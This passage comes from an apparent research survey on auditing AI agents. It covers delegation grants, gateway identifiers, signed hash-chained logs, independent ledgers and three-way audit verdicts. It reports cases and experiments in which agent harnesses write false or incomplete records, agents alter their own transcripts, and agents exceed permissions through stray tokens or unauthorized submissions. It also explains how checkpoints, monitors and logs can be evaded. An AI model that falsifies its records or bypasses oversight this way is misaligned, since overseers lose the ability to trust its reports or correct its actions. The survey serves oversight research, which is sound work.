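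Mishra and Sharad propose recording the grant when the agent acts. A gateway, a program between the agents and their tools, gives each grant an identifier, links it to the person who made the grant, and attaches it to every tool call made under that grant. In the repaired example, events 1, 3 and 5 would have one identifier and events 2, 4 and 6 another. When the assistant passes work on, the new grant can get its own identifier with a pointer to the old one. A reviewer can then find everything done under the owner's original grant, including the cleanup agent's work. If the gateway can't determine which grant applies, it records "unknown".

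A session number wouldn't serve the same purpose. Retries can spread one grant over several sessions, a second agent may start its own session, and session numbers don't show which grant another grant came from.

The paper tests the idea on simulated activity by 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. When one grant led to parallel work in several tools, sorting by trace typically recovered only 6% of the grant's events. With many retries, it recovered 4%. In the test with several cooperating agents, it typically recovered all of a grant's events, but only because the simulation happened to produce one connected trace for each grant. The paper's other results are less clear because its text and table disagree about which sorting method produced some of the worst figures.

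Using the gateway's identifiers, the researchers recovered every event that passed through it, but this result was guaranteed because they used the gateway's own records as the correct answers. In a smaller test with real tool calls, the identifiers and related fields added 247 bytes to each event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to at least 95% of calls. By the researchers' count, a typical question about a grant took 1 to 3 steps to answer instead of 6 to 14.

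An identifier doesn't show that the grant covered the action. If a malicious document tricks the assistant into deleting the tax records, the gateway will link the deletion to the owner's grant, because the assistant was working under it. Actions that bypass the gateway get no identifier.

### When the agents belong to different organizations

The assistant, the sorting agent and the cleanup agent may each belong to a different company. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, points out that existing token systems were designed for a single administration and a small number of steps. The assistant's operator would have a record of the owner's request, the sorting company would have the instruction to empty the folder, and the drive would have a record of the deletion. Diaconu and colleagues warn that nobody may be able to reconstruct such a chain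 after an incident, because each organization sees only part of it.

Supporters of verifiable delegation records want every handover to produce a record of both agents, their organizations, the time, the scope and the expiry date, with a hash that links it to the earlier chain. The hash helps a reviewer who has the records check that they fit together, but it doesn't make any organization give her its records.

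The organizations also have to mean the same thing by each permission. "Delete" might move a file to a trash folder for 30 days at one company and erase it immediately at another. A grant that looks equal or narrower could then be broader in practice, so the narrowing rule works only if someone has translated the terms first. Diaconu and colleagues forbid systems from assuming that another organization's terms match their own.

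A valid signature from an unfamiliar company isn't enough, because a dishonest company may control its own login system, authorization server and published keys, and make them all agree. Diaconu and colleagues therefore require the receiving server to keep an explicit list of organizations it trusts. Rampalli (2026), in *A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation*, treats the chain of handovers and the authorization by a named human as two separate layers of evidence. That seems right, since three companies could document every handover and still have no proof that the owner started the job.

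Withdrawing permission is also slower. Sweeney's five-second limit assumes one server that can cancel every token in the chain. Without such a server, the assistant's operator may have to tell the sorting company, which then has to tell the cleanup company. A reviewer would need to know when the owner sent the message and when each party received it.

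## Who must write the log for it to count as evidence?

Most of the checks described so far end with a reviewer reading someone's log. For the deleted tax records, the harness keeps the fullest log, which covers the instruction, the confirmation and every tool call. But the operator runs the harness and is a party to the dispute. The operator may answer that the log is signed and hash-chained, and Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that such logs now serve as audit trails. The strength of that answer depends on what the signatures and hashes protect.

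### A log with three entries

Here is a short log from the invoice agent's harness, with made-up hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:37, list the folder "Invoices 2015": 212 files | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 9:38, ask "Delete 212 files?" Reply: no | a41c | 7e09 |
| 3 | 9:40, delete 212 files | 7e09 | c5d2 |

The harness calculates each entry's hash from its number, its content and the previous hash, then signs the result. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization system with a log of this kind. The system's checking program begins at the fixed starting value, recalculates every hash and reports the first break as a gap in the numbering, a wrong previous hash, or an entry that no longer matches its own hash.

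Now somebody changes "no" to "yes" in entry 2. The new content hashes to, say, 1b83, so the check fails at entry 2. If they replace 7e09 with 1b83 there, the check fails at entry 3, which still contains 7e09. They have to recalculate entry 3 too, and sign both entries again. An outsider without the signing key can't do that, but the operator usually can, and the rewritten log then passes every check. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that if the operator runs an append-only log, others still have to trust the operator.

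A checkpoint held by another party solves this problem. At 9:41 the harness sends the latest hash, c5d2, to a company that the operator doesn't control, and the company stores it with the time. The rewritten log ends in a different hash, so it doesn't match the stored one. The checkpoint also reveals whether entries were deleted from the end of the log. Without it, entries 1 and 2 would still form a valid chain, and the deletion would leave no sign. The company receives only a hash, so it learns nothing about the owner's files.

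In *Mandato* (2026), an outside service timestamps each checkpoint, which covers a batch of log entries. The operator can still rewrite anything added since the last checkpoint, so a longer interval between checkpoints leaves more entries unprotected. A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of the log and show them to different people. *NovaFabric* (2026) adopts a defense against this in which several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it.

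None of this helps if the harness never wrote entry 3. The log then ends at 7e09, which matches the checkpoint, the signatures are valid, and the agent appears to have respected the owner's "no". *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design that stores its checkpoints on a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the events that reach the recorder but doesn't guarantee that every event does. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but that can only apply to decisions that went through its own software.

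Zhao points out that an auditing standard separates the question of whether recorded events happened from the question of whether the books record every event. Zhao also proves, under stated assumptions, that nobody can support a claim about all of an agent's actions without an independent record.

### False records with valid hashes

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen keep no append-only log, and the other three write their own, including the checksum that one of them adds.

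A language model did the audit and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the other one. People checked some of the audit's other findings, but not this one. The audit leaves out products whose source code isn't public, such as Claude Code.

The researchers then added a hash chain to one of the frameworks, a coding agent called aider, and made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a paragraph, which the model never wrote, claiming that every test had passed. All 28 records passed the hash chain's check, as designed, because nobody had changed them after aider wrote them. A signature from aider would also have been valid. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives signed, hash-chained records its highest grade for integrity, which is reasonable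 as long as nobody takes the grade to mean that the records are true.

Records can also be incomplete without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model makes several, or includes an option that SWE-agent doesn't recognize, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for another, but saves no record of the reply or the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent unmodified with GPT-5.5 and found such gaps in 19 of 28 runs. Of the 412 tool calls the model made, 37 were missing from the saved records.

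SWE-agent had rejected these calls, so a reviewer who only wants to know what happened to the files may lose little. But if the model had issued a call to delete the tax folder and SWE-agent had rejected it because of its format, the record wouldn't show the attempt. Most records in the study had no such problem. The researchers compared 365 unaltered records with an outside account of the same runs and found 33 that would mislead a reader and contained no sign of the problem. Nearly all 33 were SWE-agent's.

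### How well people and models read a record

A careful reader might still notice that something is wrong. To test this, Dai and colleagues had five harnesses each attempt fourteen programming tasks twice, for 140 runs. Eight tasks reproduced failures from real production systems, and six came from a public collection of software bugs. Three language models then read the records. The researchers also gave them the output of the failing test from before the run and the final changes to the code.

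The models had to name the fault in the code, quote their evidence and say how well supported it was. In a separate test, they had to say whether somebody had altered the record. The researchers copied 115 records and removed, rewrote or added one entry in each copy. They also recruited five people to name the fault and twenty to look for alterations.

| Reader | Named the fault | Called altered records altered | Called clean records altered | Share of evidence it considered corroborated | Share that was corroborated |
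|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% | 87% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% | 94% | 48% |
| Human readers, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% | Not measured | Not measured |

The records were clearly useful, because the models could name the fault in at most 17% of runs when they had only the final code. The models were much worse at judging the evidence for their answers. The study counted a quotation as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own words, such as a tool's output. This standard is generous because the harness files that output and could change it. Even so, the models overrated their evidence by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. Only 16% to 22% of their quotations came from material written outside the harness, and all of those came from the researchers' two items.

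Gemini found the most alterations, but it also flagged 42% of clean records, so its flags would be of little use to a reviewer. Sonnet's flags were more reliable, and nine in ten were correct. They would probably be correct less often in real disputes, where the proportion of altered records is presumably much lower than the half used in this test. Sonnet also missed half the alterations. These were careful changes, and readers might notice clumsier ones more often.

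The models had the most trouble detecting omissions. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 faithful ones, so neither could tell the difference. They did better with the invented paragraph, which Sonnet flagged in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Sonnet quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own report all 14 times. A reviewer who asks a model only to summarize a log may therefore get a summary that repeats false content.

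More careful reading would probably not reveal omissions. If an entry is missing and the rest of the log is in order, the reader has nothing to compare the log with.

### A second record outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on the computer where it runs, so Dai and colleagues placed a recorder at each point. One copies every request to the model and every reply, and the other logs every program that starts and every file that changes. Both write to a hash-chained ledger outside the harness, and a public service timestamps the latest hash. The agent must not be able to edit such a ledger either. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research found that some agents had altered parts of their own transcripts.

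Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record. The harness left out any message that appears only in the ledger, and invented or changed any message that appears only in the record.

This comparison exposed all 28 of aider's false records. A harder test used 84 new runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5, after the researchers had fixed their rules. They altered copies of 66 of the records, and the comparison reported 64 of them:

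| Alteration | Reported |
|---|---|
| Added entry | 19 of 19 |
| Rewritten entry | 16 of 17 |
| Removed entry | 29 of 30 |

The comparison flagged none of the 84 clean records as containing anything invented or changed. It reported missing entries in 15 of them, but those were real gaps left by SWE-agent. To check that the rules weren't too lenient to raise false alarms, the researchers compared clean records from this test and an earlier one with the ledgers of different runs, and all 199 failed, as they should. When they later added the other two harnesses under the same rules, the comparison reported 52 of 56 alterations and again flagged no clean records.

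The earlier test is less convincing. The comparison flagged 109 of 115 alterations, but the researchers wrote some of the exceptions to their rules after reading the records. It flagged one of 115 clean records with all the exceptions, but 37 with only the exceptions they had named beforehand. The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to write false entries that would pass. It succeeded in 35 of 100 attempts over two rounds. A rule repaired after the first round stopped all 50 attempts in the second.

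On the original 140 runs, giving the model readers the ledger changed the rate at which they named the fault by two points or less. The gain came instead from having software compare the two accounts line by line, a task that readers do badly.

The study covers five coding harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, so longer tasks may bring problems that didn't arise in it. It also assumes an honest operator, since an operator who controls both the harness and the ledger could rewrite both so that they agree. To check for this, the researchers asked the model provider for its stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. But for the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. Anyone relying on a provider's records would need to check beforehand whether it will have them.

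### Who can keep an independent record?

The model provider is one of several parties that may have a record of what an agent did. Each sees a different part of the job:

| Who keeps the record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization server | The owner's consent, the tokens issued and any withdrawal | What the agent did with a token |
| Gateway between the agent and its tools | Each request that passes through, with details such as the recipient | Requests that take another route |
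| Receiving service, such as the drive | The deletions it carried out and the token used | What the owner asked for, and actions at other services |
| Model provider | The text the model received and the tool calls it asked for | Whether the tools ran, and anything the harness did without the model |
| Monitor on the agent's computer | Programs started, whether they reported success, and files changed | What the owner asked for, and the effects on other companies' systems |

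How independent these records are depends on who runs each system. In an example from Zhao, a firm's agent sends documents by email, and the firm's mail gateway hashes every attachment itself, so the agent can't misreport what it sent. Zhao calls the gateway's log the independent record, but the firm's own IT department exports it, so the log is independent of the agent but not of the firm. In a dispute with the firm, an outsider would have good reason to ask for the recipient's mail records too.

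When the model provider is also the operator, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face incident, its records are not independent of the operator. If the operator runs an open model on its own machines, there is no outside provider.

Where there is an outside provider, its copy is probably the best evidence of what the model had been told when it acted. But the provider receives whatever the harness sends, even if it is false. Dai and colleagues built a harness that showed the model a false test result and wrote the same result in its own record, so the copy of the model traffic contained it too. The monitor on the computer had logged that the test program reported a failure. This exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 normal runs. The provider's copy can also lack the last tool result of a run, because the harness may never send it back to the model.

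A record can be independent and still omit the detail in dispute. Zhao notes that the minimum audit fields in AIMS include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log that meets this minimum could show that the agent sent an email but omit the address. In Zhou and Zhang's example, such a log might not show whether the summary went to Alice or Bob.

For the old invoices, the drive's log could show 212 deletions at 9:40 under the token "tok-77f3", and the provider's copy could show that the model requested them after receiving the owner's "no". With both, a reviewer would hardly need the harness's log. But if the owner clicked "no" and the harness sent the model "yes", the provider's copy would contain the "yes", and the drive's log would contain nothing about the question. No system outside the harness would have a record of the click, whereas an approval through the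 authorization server would have left one.

The harness's log has some value as evidence even without outside support. An entry in the operator's own log showing that the agent lacked permission would be an admission against interest, which makes it much stronger evidence than an entry showing that the agent had permission.

### Writing the record before the action

A gateway can also block any action it hasn't yet recorded. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a gateway that checks six conditions before each action, including whether it can reach its evidence store. If it can't, it blocks the action. If all six conditions hold, it records the action, its details, the agent, the agent's scope, the policy version and the decision, and only then lets the action run. In a test with the store unavailable, the gateway blocked the action as intended.

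For the invoice job, the gateway would record "delete 212 files in Invoices 2015, allowed" before the drive received the request. If a program acts first and writes afterwards, a crash in between loses the entry, and an operator who sees the result can decide not to record it.

Muruaga calls the resulting audit trail complete because no action runs without evidence, but this is true only of actions that go through the gateway. An agent that finds a stray token, as in the PocketOS case, may be able to contact the service directly unless the service accepts requests only from the gateway. Muruaga also assumes that nobody can compromise the gateway or the store and recommends keeping the latest hash somewhere independent.

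A log entry written before the action shows that the gateway allowed the deletion, but not that the drive carried it out, because the connection may have failed in between. *LEANGUARD* (2026) records each permitted call as a reservation before the tool runs, and an action allowed only once can't run again while its outcome is unknown. For example, a shopping agent that got no reply from the shop couldn't order a second pair of running shoes.

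PunkGo, the system that Zhang (2026) proposes in *Right to History* for people who run agents on their own computers, checks an action against the agent's permissions and records it in a tamper-evident log, but doesn't carry it out. When an agent runs a program, it does so itself and then submits a report, and PunkGo checks only that the report has the right format. Zhang acknowledges that the log therefore contains what agents claim to have done. An agent that deletes a folder and submits nothing leaves no entry. The main exception is an action that the user's rules hold for approval, because PunkGo logs the request before the user answers.

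Zhang reports that PunkGo passed a completeness test of 20 actions, recording all 15 permitted ones and rejecting the other 5 without an entry. Because the test submitted every action to PunkGo, it couldn't detect the most important omission here, an action the agent never reports. Without entries for rejected actions, a reviewer also can't see whether the agent kept trying to exceed its permission.

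PunkGo doesn't protect against someone with full control of the computer, who could stop it and rebuild the log. On a personal machine, that person is normally the owner. The log could help the owner find out what her agent did, provided the agent reported it. A stranger harmed by the agent would have much less reason to trust the log, unless the owner had been sending checkpoints to someone else before the dispute began.

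## What verdict do the records allow when they agree, conflict or are missing?

Suppose a reviewer of the deleted tax records has the logs from the drive, the authorization server and the operator. She still needs a rule for reaching a verdict from them, and she should choose it before she reads them. Otherwise the operator can cite the broad token, the owner can cite her own five words, and both can claim that the records support them. Zhao borrows a remedy from auditors, who ask before accepting a job whether there are suitable criteria to judge by and whether they can get the evidence.

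### Four things to settle first

By Zhao's definition, a claim about an agent is auditable when it specifies:

1. the policy and its version;
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers;
3. the records needed to check it, which the reviewer must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
4. the rule for reaching a verdict.

"Our agent is safe" specifies neither an action nor a policy. "The agent had permission to delete the files" specifies the action but still gives no policy. A reviewer could check the claim "Before the agent deleted any file on 1 December, the owner had approved that file by name through the drive's authorization server" by comparing the drive's list of deletions with the server's list of approvals. The operator would probably prefer the claim that the token's scope covered every deletion, which a reviewer could also check. The two claims may well get opposite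 verdicts, and writing them down before checking at least shows that the two sides are arguing about different claims.

For a claim that every action met a policy, Zhao allows three verdicts:

- *Contradicted*: the records establish that at least one action within the claim broke the policy. If the breach is an absence, such as a missing grant, the record that should hold the grant must be complete for the relevant period.
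- *Supported*: the records show that they captured every action within the claim and that each one met the policy.
- *Undecidable*: anything else. The reviewer then names the missing record.

The idea of a third value is older than AI agents. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) marks each fact as true, false or unknown because real logs may be incomplete. *Auditable Agents*, the framework that Zhao extends, applies the idea to individual agent actions. It includes a proof that if every relevant entry lacks a field the policy depends on, nobody can determine from those entries whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains.

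An undecidable claim has not passed. *Operational Identity* (2026), which describes an audit scheme with a similar third verdict, warns against reporting undecided cases together with passes, because a system that nobody can examine would then appear to conform.

### The firm that approves every email

Zhao works through an example with invented records. A firm's agent summarizes the documents in one folder and emails documents to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao rewrites the statement as a claim about one month:

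| Element | The March claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash |
| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm, 1–31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's own log; the authorization server's log of grants; the delivery log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass |
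| Decision rule | The three verdicts above, with the gateway's log as evidence of which emails went out |

The new claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once, and it does not cover emails without attachments. The March claim would still be true if the agent pasted the whole folder into the body of an email.

The example then goes through five states of the evidence:

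| What the reviewer has | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A. The agent's settings only | March claim undecidable |
| B. Three matching records of email tx-19 | This email met P-7 |
| C. A confirmation for email tx-23, but no grant | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D. Email tx-31, with the server's log for that hour lost | Undecidable for this email |
| E. A valid signed log with three emails, while the gateway shows four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

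The settings in state A allow the agent to email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. They also show that the firm has set up an approval step, but they can't show what the agent sent in March.

In state B, the server logged at 10:02:11 on 4 March that the user Alvarez had approved a grant for a particular recipient and attachment. At 10:02:15 the gateway logged a delivery to that recipient, with a matching hash that it had calculated itself. The same grant appears in the agent's log. The finding is solid because three different systems wrote the records, but it covers only one email.

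Two days later the agent sent an attachment to a press address. The agent's log records a confirmation from its chat window but no grant. The gateway delivered the email, and the server's log has no grant that covers it. Alvarez may have clicked yes and meant it, but P-7 requires a grant, and a click in the agent's own window is not one. The email therefore broke P-7, and one such email is enough to contradict a claim about every email. This verdict holds only if the server's log is complete for the whole period in which somebody could have issued a suitable grant, which may begin before March.

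For tx-31, the agent's log names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link the entry to other records. The server's log for that hour disappeared during a storage migration. It may have contained a valid grant or nothing relevant, so a reviewer can't infer from its absence that a breach occurred in March. Zhao reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. This seems important because an operator who expected a bad verdict could otherwise get "undecidable" instead by deliberately losing the log.

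The missing hour of records probably doesn't help the firm with email tx-23. P-7 requires approval before sending, and if the firm numbers its emails in order, tx-23 went out before the missing hour began.

In state E, the agent's signed, hash-chained log passes its checks. It lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that doesn't write to its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao suggests that the gateway record which program sends each message. Even then, the reviewer would need to rule out a grant for the fourth email during the hour missing from the server's records.

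### Two histories with the same records

Zhao proves which verdicts are possible in a simplified model of the firm. In this model, the *audited party* is the agent together with the team that runs it. It writes its own log and may omit actions, but it never records an action it didn't take. An *independent writer*, such as the gateway or the authorization server, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter or forge its records. If the authorization server records an approval under a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.

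A decision rule is *sound* if it never calls a false claim supported or a true claim contradicted, in any history of the month that fits these assumptions. Consider two such histories, in which *a*, *b* and *c* are emails:

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| A person has approved grants for | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* |
| The agent's log lists | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* |
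| The gateway's log lists | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b*, *c* |
| "Every email had a grant" is | True | False |

Zhao's *same-records lemma* covers a reviewer who has only the agent's log. If two histories leave her with the same records, and the claim is true in one and false in the other, a sound rule must answer "undecidable" in both. The verdict depends only on the records, so it must be the same in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true.

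The reviewer may still think one history is much more likely than the other. The lemma only rules out reporting that opinion as something the records establish.

The gateway's log lets the reviewer tell the two histories apart, but she also needs the server's log of grants, because an entry for *c* shows only that the agent sent it. Under Zhao's first proposition, "contradicted" is correct in every history with the same records if those records show an email within the claim and a complete log of grants has no grant covering it. The agent must have sent the email, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party doesn't invent actions. Any grant for it would be in the complete log. The claim is therefore false, and the reviewer doesn't need to check any other emails.

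A verdict of "supported" has three necessary conditions. The first is coverage, meaning that the evidence must rule out an unrecorded breach. Suppose somebody could add one unapproved email to any history without changing the independent records. If they added it to a history in which the claim is true, and the agent left it out of its log, the claim would become false but all the records would stay the same. By the lemma, no sound rule could then answer "supported".

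The independent records must also show that a person approved the details the policy requires. If a grant names the recipient but omits the attachment's hash, the person may have approved the meeting agenda while the agent sent the client list. The records would be the same if the person had approved the client list, so the lemma applies again. It also applies if only the agent's log contains the approval.

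The last condition is completeness. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints can't ensure that the agent's log is complete, because an email the agent never logged doesn't change any of them.

Zhao proves only that the three conditions are necessary for support, so meeting them may not be sufficient. In the March case, support also requires a gateway that no email can bypass.

### Why it takes less to contradict a claim than to support it

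The March claim is about *every* email, so one exception makes it false. If the agent sent 1,000 emails and the reviewer matched 999 of them to grants, the claim would still lack support. She could reject it without checking the rest if she proved that even one email had no grant.

To contradict the claim in state C, though, the reviewer needed a complete log of grants, because the breach consisted partly in the lack of a grant. If P-7 had instead banned all emails to press addresses, she would have needed only proof that the agent sent this one.

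*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) separately reaches a similar result for a monitor that must detect breaches by combining reports from several machines. An adversary can block reports but can't forge them. A report that arrives can therefore help prove a breach, but the absence of one proves nothing unless the monitor has confirmed that it has all the relevant reports.

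Their proof also compares two histories. In one, a machine sends the last report needed to prove a breach, but the adversary blocks it. In the other, the event described in that report never happened, so there was no report to send. The monitor receives the same reports in both histories, so if it must answer either "breach" or "no breach" by a deadline, it will be wrong in one of them.

One study tested monitors on a swarm of four simulated robots whose plans came from a language model. Nine incidents broke rules that applied to the swarm as a whole. Monitors that each watched one robot reported no breach in any of the nine. A central monitor that couldn't report missing evidence gave a false all-clear in three, and the study's own design gave none. In that design, robots number their reports, so if reports 1, 2 and 4 arrive, the monitor can detect that 3 is missing. A missing last report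 leaves no gap in the numbering, so each robot also regularly sends a short summary with its highest report number so far. Dropping the summaries reduced the data sent by less than 7% but led to 25 false all-clears in 72 checks.

Numbering works here because the robots don't hide their own events. An agent that leaves an email out of its log can give that email's number to the next one, so no gap appears. Kekatos and colleagues accept that detecting such omissions requires an independent witness, and Zhao reaches the same requirement from different assumptions.

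A practicing auditor might find Zhao's standard for support too strict. Auditors often test a sample and overlook errors too small to matter, and Zhao deliberately leaves both practices aside. If a firm matches 999 of 1,000 emails to grants, that result is useful to its customers, but it is lost in the verdict "undecidable". The firm could instead claim that at least 99% of the emails had grants. The reviewer could support that claim with one email unresolved, provided she knew that there were only 1,000.

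### When the assumptions fail

The assumption that every external email passes through the gateway is probably the easiest to break. An agent with a web browser might send email from a private webmail account. The gateway's log would then be accurate but incomplete, and the reviewer could no longer call the March claim supported. The contradiction from tx-23 would remain, because other emails can't change it.

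The reviewer can look for missing emails only if she has some idea of what to expect. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, suggests measuring coverage, the share of expected events that have a validated record. If the firm's case files list 40 documents that the agent should have sent in March, and the gateway's log contains 38 of them, coverage is 95%. The list must not come from the gateway's log, or any emails missing from the log would be missing from the list too. Even 100% coverage wouldn't rule out an unrecorded email to a journalist, because nobody would have listed it as expected. Brömme concedes that gateways and observers can't show that nothing happened outside the system.

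Closing the other routes helps more. In part of their study of agent records, Dai and colleagues confined each run to a network whose only exit was the recorder, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. A firm could restrict its email agent in a similar way. The reviewer should then ask for evidence that the restriction was in place throughout March.

Shared accounts can undermine either verdict. In state E, someone else may have used the agent's email account, so the reviewer can't count the fourth email against the agent. If Alvarez shares a login with an assistant, the grant for tx-19 may not show that Alvarez approved anything, and a month of matching grants would no longer support the claim.

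The reviewer can attribute tx-23 to the agent because the agent's own log records that it sent the email. This attribution is guaranteed in the model because the model assumes that the audited party never invents an action. But an employee who had leaked a file to the press might welcome a log entry that attributed the leak to the agent. If the team that runs the agent can edit the agent's log, the reviewer should ask for the gateway's record of which program sent the message.

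An independent writer can also make honest mistakes. The approval of tx-19 is recorded four seconds before the delivery, but the two times come from clocks on different systems. If the server's clock ran five seconds slow, the approval came after the delivery, and the email broke P-7.

An unnoticed loss of records is worse than the loss in state D. If the storage migration had dropped an hour of grants without anyone noticing, the server's log would have looked complete, and the reviewer might have called a properly approved email a breach. An unnoticed gap in the gateway's log could hide a breach and produce false support.

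Kekatos and colleagues tested this kind of loss by destroying a machine that collected the robots' reports, along with the reports it had not yet passed on. When that machine had also numbered the reports, the surviving records showed no gap, and the monitor gave a false all-clear in all six runs. It gave no false all-clears when each robot numbered its own reports and the monitor judged only the period for which it had confirmed that every robot's reports were complete. A reviewer could limit her verdict on the March emails in the same way. If 20 March is the last day for which she can confirm that the logs are complete, she can give a verdict on the first twenty days and leave the rest open.

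Collusion is harder to detect. The identity team, which exports the log of grants, and the IT department, which is responsible for the gateway's log, both work for the firm whose claim is under review. If the identity team added a backdated grant for tx-23, the records would no longer show a breach. The change would be detectable if someone outside the firm held an earlier checkpoint of the server's log. If IT and the agent's team both deleted the email from their logs, the firm would have no record of its delivery, although the newspaper would still have the email.

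Independent records may also contradict each other. Zhao's model excludes this by assuming that the records' writers are accurate. Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, adds the result "measurement invalid" for records that conflict or turn out to belong to a different source. If the server's export contains the grant for tx-19 and its backup doesn't, the reviewer should first find out what went wrong with the server. But if the records show that the gateway delivered something different from what Alvarez approved, both may be accurate, and the agent may have sent the wrong file.

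### Trials of three-way verdicts

Zhao did not test the method on a real audit. The proposed test would start with complete records of known breaches, then remove fields, whole records or the independent log, and re-sign the shortened agent log. It would measure correct verdicts, correct "undecidable" answers, false findings of contradiction and the time each check takes. It should also count false findings of support separately, because these would mislead a customer who relied on the claim.

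Han's study comes closest to such a test. Han took runs in which several agents worked together and replayed them from the point where a particular rule applied. Han left the rule intact in one replay, broke it in another, and broke and then restored it in a third, so the right answer for each was known. A language model then classified sets of records as establishing a breach, ruling one out or leaving the question open.

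Han had removed decisive records from 768 of the sets, so the right answer for those was "unknown". With a general prompt, the model still gave a firm verdict on 576 of them, or 75%. In 138 of 1,152 comparisons, it reversed its verdict when given fewer records. Han proves that such reversals should never happen, because removing records can turn a firm verdict into "unknown" but can't turn a breach into compliance or the reverse, provided that nobody still treats the shortened records as complete.

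When the prompt explained what counted as a breach and which records could prove it, unjustified firm verdicts fell to 53 of 533. Adding worked examples reduced them to 8 of 435. But the model produced valid answers for only 78% and 67% of all the sets under these two prompts, respectively, and the result is inconclusive by the criteria Han fixed in advance. The improvement is large enough to suggest that reviewers who use a model should give it the decision rule in writing, although the same improvement may not occur in other systems. With the first prompt, the model never changed its verdict when Han removed irrelevant records from the main tests, but it did so in 15 of 28 cases from a system that other people had built.

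Undecidable verdicts may also be very common in practice. Han checked 156 records from a public collection of multi-agent runs. None contained enough information to establish a breach of the study's rules. Nine contained enough to rule out one narrow kind of failure, and the other 147 were not enough to decide anything. In *DEMM-Bench*, Solozobov (2026) found a related problem using 64 synthetic cases. In 75% of them, a test that treated any trace of a decision as sufficient evidence led to conclusions stronger than the evidence supported.

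*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) relies on Zhao's finding that a record written only by the audited party can't show that nothing is missing, but it does not test Zhao's method. It studies a different kind of record, which explains why somebody gave an item a status such as "accepted" or "released". An automated format check accepted a record whose claim, rule and scope were all empty, and a false record could pass every automated check in the study. The same could happen with Zhao's four elements. A firm could fill in all four but name a gateway that half its email never passes through, and only somebody who inspected the mail system would find out.

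## Can an action fit every recorded permission and still go against the owner's wishes?

Even after a verdict of "supported", the owner can accept that the token's scope covered deleting her tax records and still object that she never wanted them deleted.

*Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, describes this kind of threat as "the valid request made for an invalid reason". It covers authority that fails while every system works as designed, and lists five ways this can happen. The permission may be too broad, it may leave no adequate record, or nobody may check it at the moment of action. A system may confirm who the agent is without checking whether it should still be acting. The agent may also misread the instruction, like a person who goes out for milk and returns with the wrong kind. A person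 who is unsure can stop and ask, but an agent may carry on, and much faster.

In a reported real-world case, an AI agent and a human wrote an IETF draft about this gap and submitted it through a public GitHub route. The authorization record showed a valid contributor, but the working group had not authorized the submission, and no system compared the two facts.

### How a task becomes a list of scopes

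*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a precise task, "transfer $100 from my account to Bob". Under OAuth, the bank can only ask the owner whether the agent may make transfers. If she agrees, the scope she grants leaves out the amount, the recipient and the fact that she wanted a single transfer. When the researchers changed only the amount or the recipient, a check of the scope alone let every request through.

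Narrower scopes only partly help. A limit of $500 still allows a payment of $499 when the owner asked for $100. A bank would need an enormous number of scopes to cover every recipient and amount. No scope written in advance can set the amount for "a quarter of my Citi balance", because it depends on the balance at the time.

The scopes also depend on how the agent chooses to do the job. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for writing a report. One processes the approved records locally, while the other retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. Someone who sees only the second plan will conclude that the agent needs permission to share the data, although it could write the report without sharing any. Kasselman and colleagues tell agents to request only the minimum scopes a task needs, but the AIMS draft gives no method for finding that minimum because it leaves out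 the translation from task to scopes.

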